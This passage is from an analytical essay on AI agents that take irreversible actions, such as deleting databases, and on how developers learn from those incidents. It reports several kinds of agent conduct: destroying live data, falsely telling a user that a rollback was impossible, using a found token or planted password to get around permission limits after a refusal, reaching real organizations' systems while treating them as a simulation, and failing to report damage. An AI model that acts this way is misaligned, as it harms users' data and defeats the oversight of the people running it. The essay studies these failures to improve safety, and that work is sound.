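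Making an action reversible had a mixed effect. When Zhao and colleagues gave 13 earlier agents a tool that could undo the action, the agents that had previously held back acted more often. An undo tool protects a user who knows that something may need undoing. But of the 12 agents that acted despite a count of two, 11 told the user about the doubt in at most half of the runs in which they acted.

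Experience in deployment can also make an agent less careful. In an example from *The Memory Trap* (2026), a user asks an agent to delete a file the user added that morning. When the agent asks for confirmation, the user tells it to just do it. The agent then saves a note that this user prefers action to confirmation, "even for irreversible actions". Later the user asks it to remove a failing step that reapplies the access rules for stored data. In ten runs without the note, the agent never behaved unsafely. The paper warns that agents overgeneralise from harmless interactions like the first one. The user's instruction was about a single unimportant file, but the agent's note applies it to everything the user owns.

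### Deleted databases

Companies have already had to deal with irreversible or nearly irreversible actions by agents. In July 2025, an agent on the coding platform Replit deleted the live database of a customer's application during a declared freeze on changes. It then told the customer that a rollback was impossible, but the platform's rollback restored the data. In February 2026, another agent destroyed the database of DataTalks.Club, an online community for data professionals, together with its automated backups. Amazon's support staff recovered the data a day later from an internal copy.

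In April 2026, an agent at the software company PocketOS ran into a credential problem during a task in a test environment. It found an access token in an unrelated file and used it to delete the storage volume that held the live database and its backups. The hosting provider recovered the data from its own backups. *When an AI agent makes a mistake in a database* (Kaya, Bozoğlan and Gündoğdu, 2026) points out that instructions did not stop the agent in any of these three cases, and that each time a layer the agent could not reach saved the data.

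Other losses seem to have been worse. In July 2026, Claude Opus 5 mistook a live database for a test one and destroyed it, and backups saved only part of the data, according to *«База данных уничтожена. Виноват я» — так ИИ сообщил о своей ошибке* (Antipov, 2026) on the Russian news site SecurityLab. An agent with access to a production server wiped the finished season of a television show weeks before its release, according to Tom's Hardware's *Unsupervised AI agent reportedly deletes TV show's entire edit weeks before release*.

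Kaya and colleagues ran 9,468 trials of small language models working on nine database systems to find out what determines the damage. The tasks contained hazards that the instructions did not mention, such as a request to free disk space when a backup was taking up room. With default settings, the share of trials that permanently lost protected records ranged from zero on Cassandra, which takes a snapshot before certain large deletions, to 15 per cent on MySQL and SQLite. Loss rates varied about as much between models, from 3.0 to 16.8 per cent.

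These figures overstate the harm in one respect, because in more than half of the trials with a loss, the agent lost only a backup copy of one table. Larger models might also make fewer mistakes. The most useful result doesn't depend on the model. When a script made 22 standard mistakes on four systems, the minimum backup setup that the vendors recommend undid every loss of protected records. A backup in effect makes part of the world resettable, as long as the agent can't delete the backup too.

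Restricting an agent's permissions helped less consistently. In 24 of 4,032 trials, agents with restricted access found and used an administrator's password that the researchers had planted in the data. Most did so after the system had refused an action they attempted.

### Mistaking the real world for a simulation

The agent in Antipov's report mistook a live system for a test system. Models made by the AI company Anthropic made a similar error during security tests, with more serious consequences. The models were told that they were in a simulation without internet access, but the test environment was misconfigured, and they gained unauthorised access to real organisations' systems. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (September 2026) concludes that the models tended to disregard or misread evidence that their surroundings were real, and pursued their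 tasks recklessly.

Training with resets could plausibly contribute to such errors. If software restores the environment after each attempt, an agent can earn its reward for finishing the task without being penalised for the damage it leaves behind. An agent trained almost entirely in simulations may also come to assume that any new situation is simulated. Suppose 999 out of 1,000 training situations were simulated, and the agent starts from that proportion. If it then sees evidence that is 100 times as likely in the real world as in a simulation, it should still put the odds at about 10 to 1 in favour of a simulation. That calculation would be correct in another training episode but badly wrong in deployment.

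Anthropic raises part of this idea itself, writing that its models may be biased towards concluding that they are in a simulation whenever they are uncertain, because many of its training environments are simulations. But it found no definitive root cause, and its assessment does not establish that simulated training caused the errors, let alone that resets did. Milder forms of biased reasoning appeared in training but did not become more common as it went on, although one might expect them to if training rewarded them.

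Another finding suggests that the models' starting beliefs don't explain everything. When Anthropic showed fresh copies of one model the same evidence piece by piece, without the rest of the record, the copies were much more likely to recognise that the system was real. They had the same training, so the difference must have come from something in the record, such as the statement that the test was a simulation or the model's commitment to a task it was already pursuing. Anthropic also reports that clearer evidence of a real environment did not meaningfully change this model's behaviour until the evidence became unambiguous.

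Simulation and resets are also separate. A simulated company could preserve the effects of every mistake an agent makes for a simulated year, and a robot in a real laboratory can start each trial from the same position. To isolate the effect of resets, developers could train two copies of a model on the same simulated tasks, let damage persist between tasks for only one copy, and compare how the two treat a system that might be real. Anthropic has instead tested training on tasks that a legitimate obstacle makes impossible, where the model earns a reward only if it stops. A version of the model with more of this training showed much less biased reasoning in simulated tests.

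### Deployed copies as a population

Defenders of the reply from many lives can answer that no deployed model is on its own, since thousands of copies may be working at once. When one copy does something disastrous in a situation with no reset, its developer can still correct the others. On this view, the copies form a population, with the developer as its outer process.

This outer process has advantages over natural selection. The developer can update every copy within days of a single incident, whereas a lesson that spreads through births needs many generations. The developer also has a record of what the agent saw and did, often with its written reasoning, and can restart the model from any point in that record, alter the evidence and see whether the model chooses differently, which hospital records don't allow. But restarting restores only the model's side of events, so the developer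 has to guess or simulate how the world would have responded.

Companies have already changed their practices after incidents. After the loss at PocketOS, the hosting provider changed its system to delay deletions. Anthropic added tests that resemble its own incidents and monitors that stop a run if a model unexpectedly reaches the internet. It acknowledges that its testing probably has other gaps. In a simulated version of the most serious incident, the model involved took a severely harmful action in about 80 per cent of runs, and two newer models did so in about 30 per cent.

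That improvement supports the reply less than it seems to. Anthropic had not been tracking biased reasoning closely before it investigated the incidents, and it attributes the decline to training changes made for other reasons. The newer models' progress therefore doesn't measure what a developer can learn from an incident. Models trained with the incidents in mind may not provide that measurement for some time.

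A population can learn in this way only if somebody notices the failure. Anthropic searched about 141,000 records in July 2026 and missed an incident from January that it found only in August. It then widened the search to about 481 million records. One of its existing monitors would probably have missed the most serious incident, because the model's written reasoning led the monitor to treat the surroundings as simulated. In Kaya and colleagues' trials, agents that caused damage left no usable account of it in at least 20 per cent of cases, mostly because they ran out of turns before reporting.

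The knowledge also has to reach other developers, whose models may share the weakness. In *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (July 2026), Anthropic encouraged other laboratories to conduct similar reviews. *The Agent Incident Registry* (Kumar, HN and colleagues, 2026) collects 487 public records of events involving AI agents. Of these, 92 were failures that no attacker triggered, whereas all 1,054 cases in a widely used security test that the paper examines involve an attacker.

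Somebody suffered real harm in 87 of the 92 failures. The registry therefore includes few near misses, although developers could learn much the same lesson from them with far less harm. It also doesn't count the times agents worked without incident, so Kumar and colleagues warn against using it to estimate how often agents fail. Developers can learn from it that a certain kind of mistake is possible, but not which habits prevent it.

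Learning from incidents also requires survivors, including people who can correct the next version. Like a catastrophe that wipes out a species, a failure that disabled the developer, or the wider society it depends on, would leave nobody to use the record. Every incident described here left the developer and nearly all of its records intact.

### When every copy is the same

Failures also have to be spread out in time. Suppose 10,000 copies of a model are in use, and each copy that meets a certain situation has a 90 per cent chance of destroying its user's data. If 50 copies meet the situation each day and the developer needs two weeks to find and correct the fault, about 630 users lose their data before the correction protects the rest. If a software update exposes all 10,000 copies to the situation within an hour, about 9,000 users lose their data before the developer can correct the fault.

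Animals in a population differ, so a new danger often spares some of them, but copies of a model have the same parameters and so tend to make the same mistakes. In one of Anthropic's incidents, four runs of a model attacked the same real target. All four had received the same task, so this doesn't show that copies would fail together in different circumstances. But Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (August 2026) mentions that the model behind the most serious of these incidents also took unauthorised actions online in a test by the UK AI Security Institute, which had deliberately given it internet access.

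Developers also learn little from comparing identical copies. If one copy destroys a database and another does not, the second may never have met the same situation, or may have chosen differently by chance. In either case, the developer has not found a trait to give the other copies. A developer can learn more from a mixture of models. In Zhao and colleagues' test with a count of two records, 23 of the 36 earlier agents acted in more than half of their runs, and 13 did not. If everyone had been using one of the 23, most requests of this kind would have led to an unchecked irreversible action. With a mixture, some agents would have held back, and a developer could have found that the agents that opened the second record rarely acted.

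One clear benefit of identical copies is that a lesson from one applies exactly to the others. We may learn little from an animal's death about the risks to a heavier or faster relative, but whatever misled one copy of a model will probably mislead the next. A developer that finds the right correction can protect all the copies at once.

A wrong correction spreads as quickly as a right one. While training one of its models, Anthropic left out some early exercises in stopping at obstacles, partly because of weak signs that they made the model lazy and because employees found the version without them more usable. Anthropic now considers this a mistake that probably contributed to the model's unusually poor behaviour. A harmful mutation in a wild population begins in one animal, and selection can remove it before it spreads, whereas Anthropic's decision affected every copy of the model from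 the day of its release.
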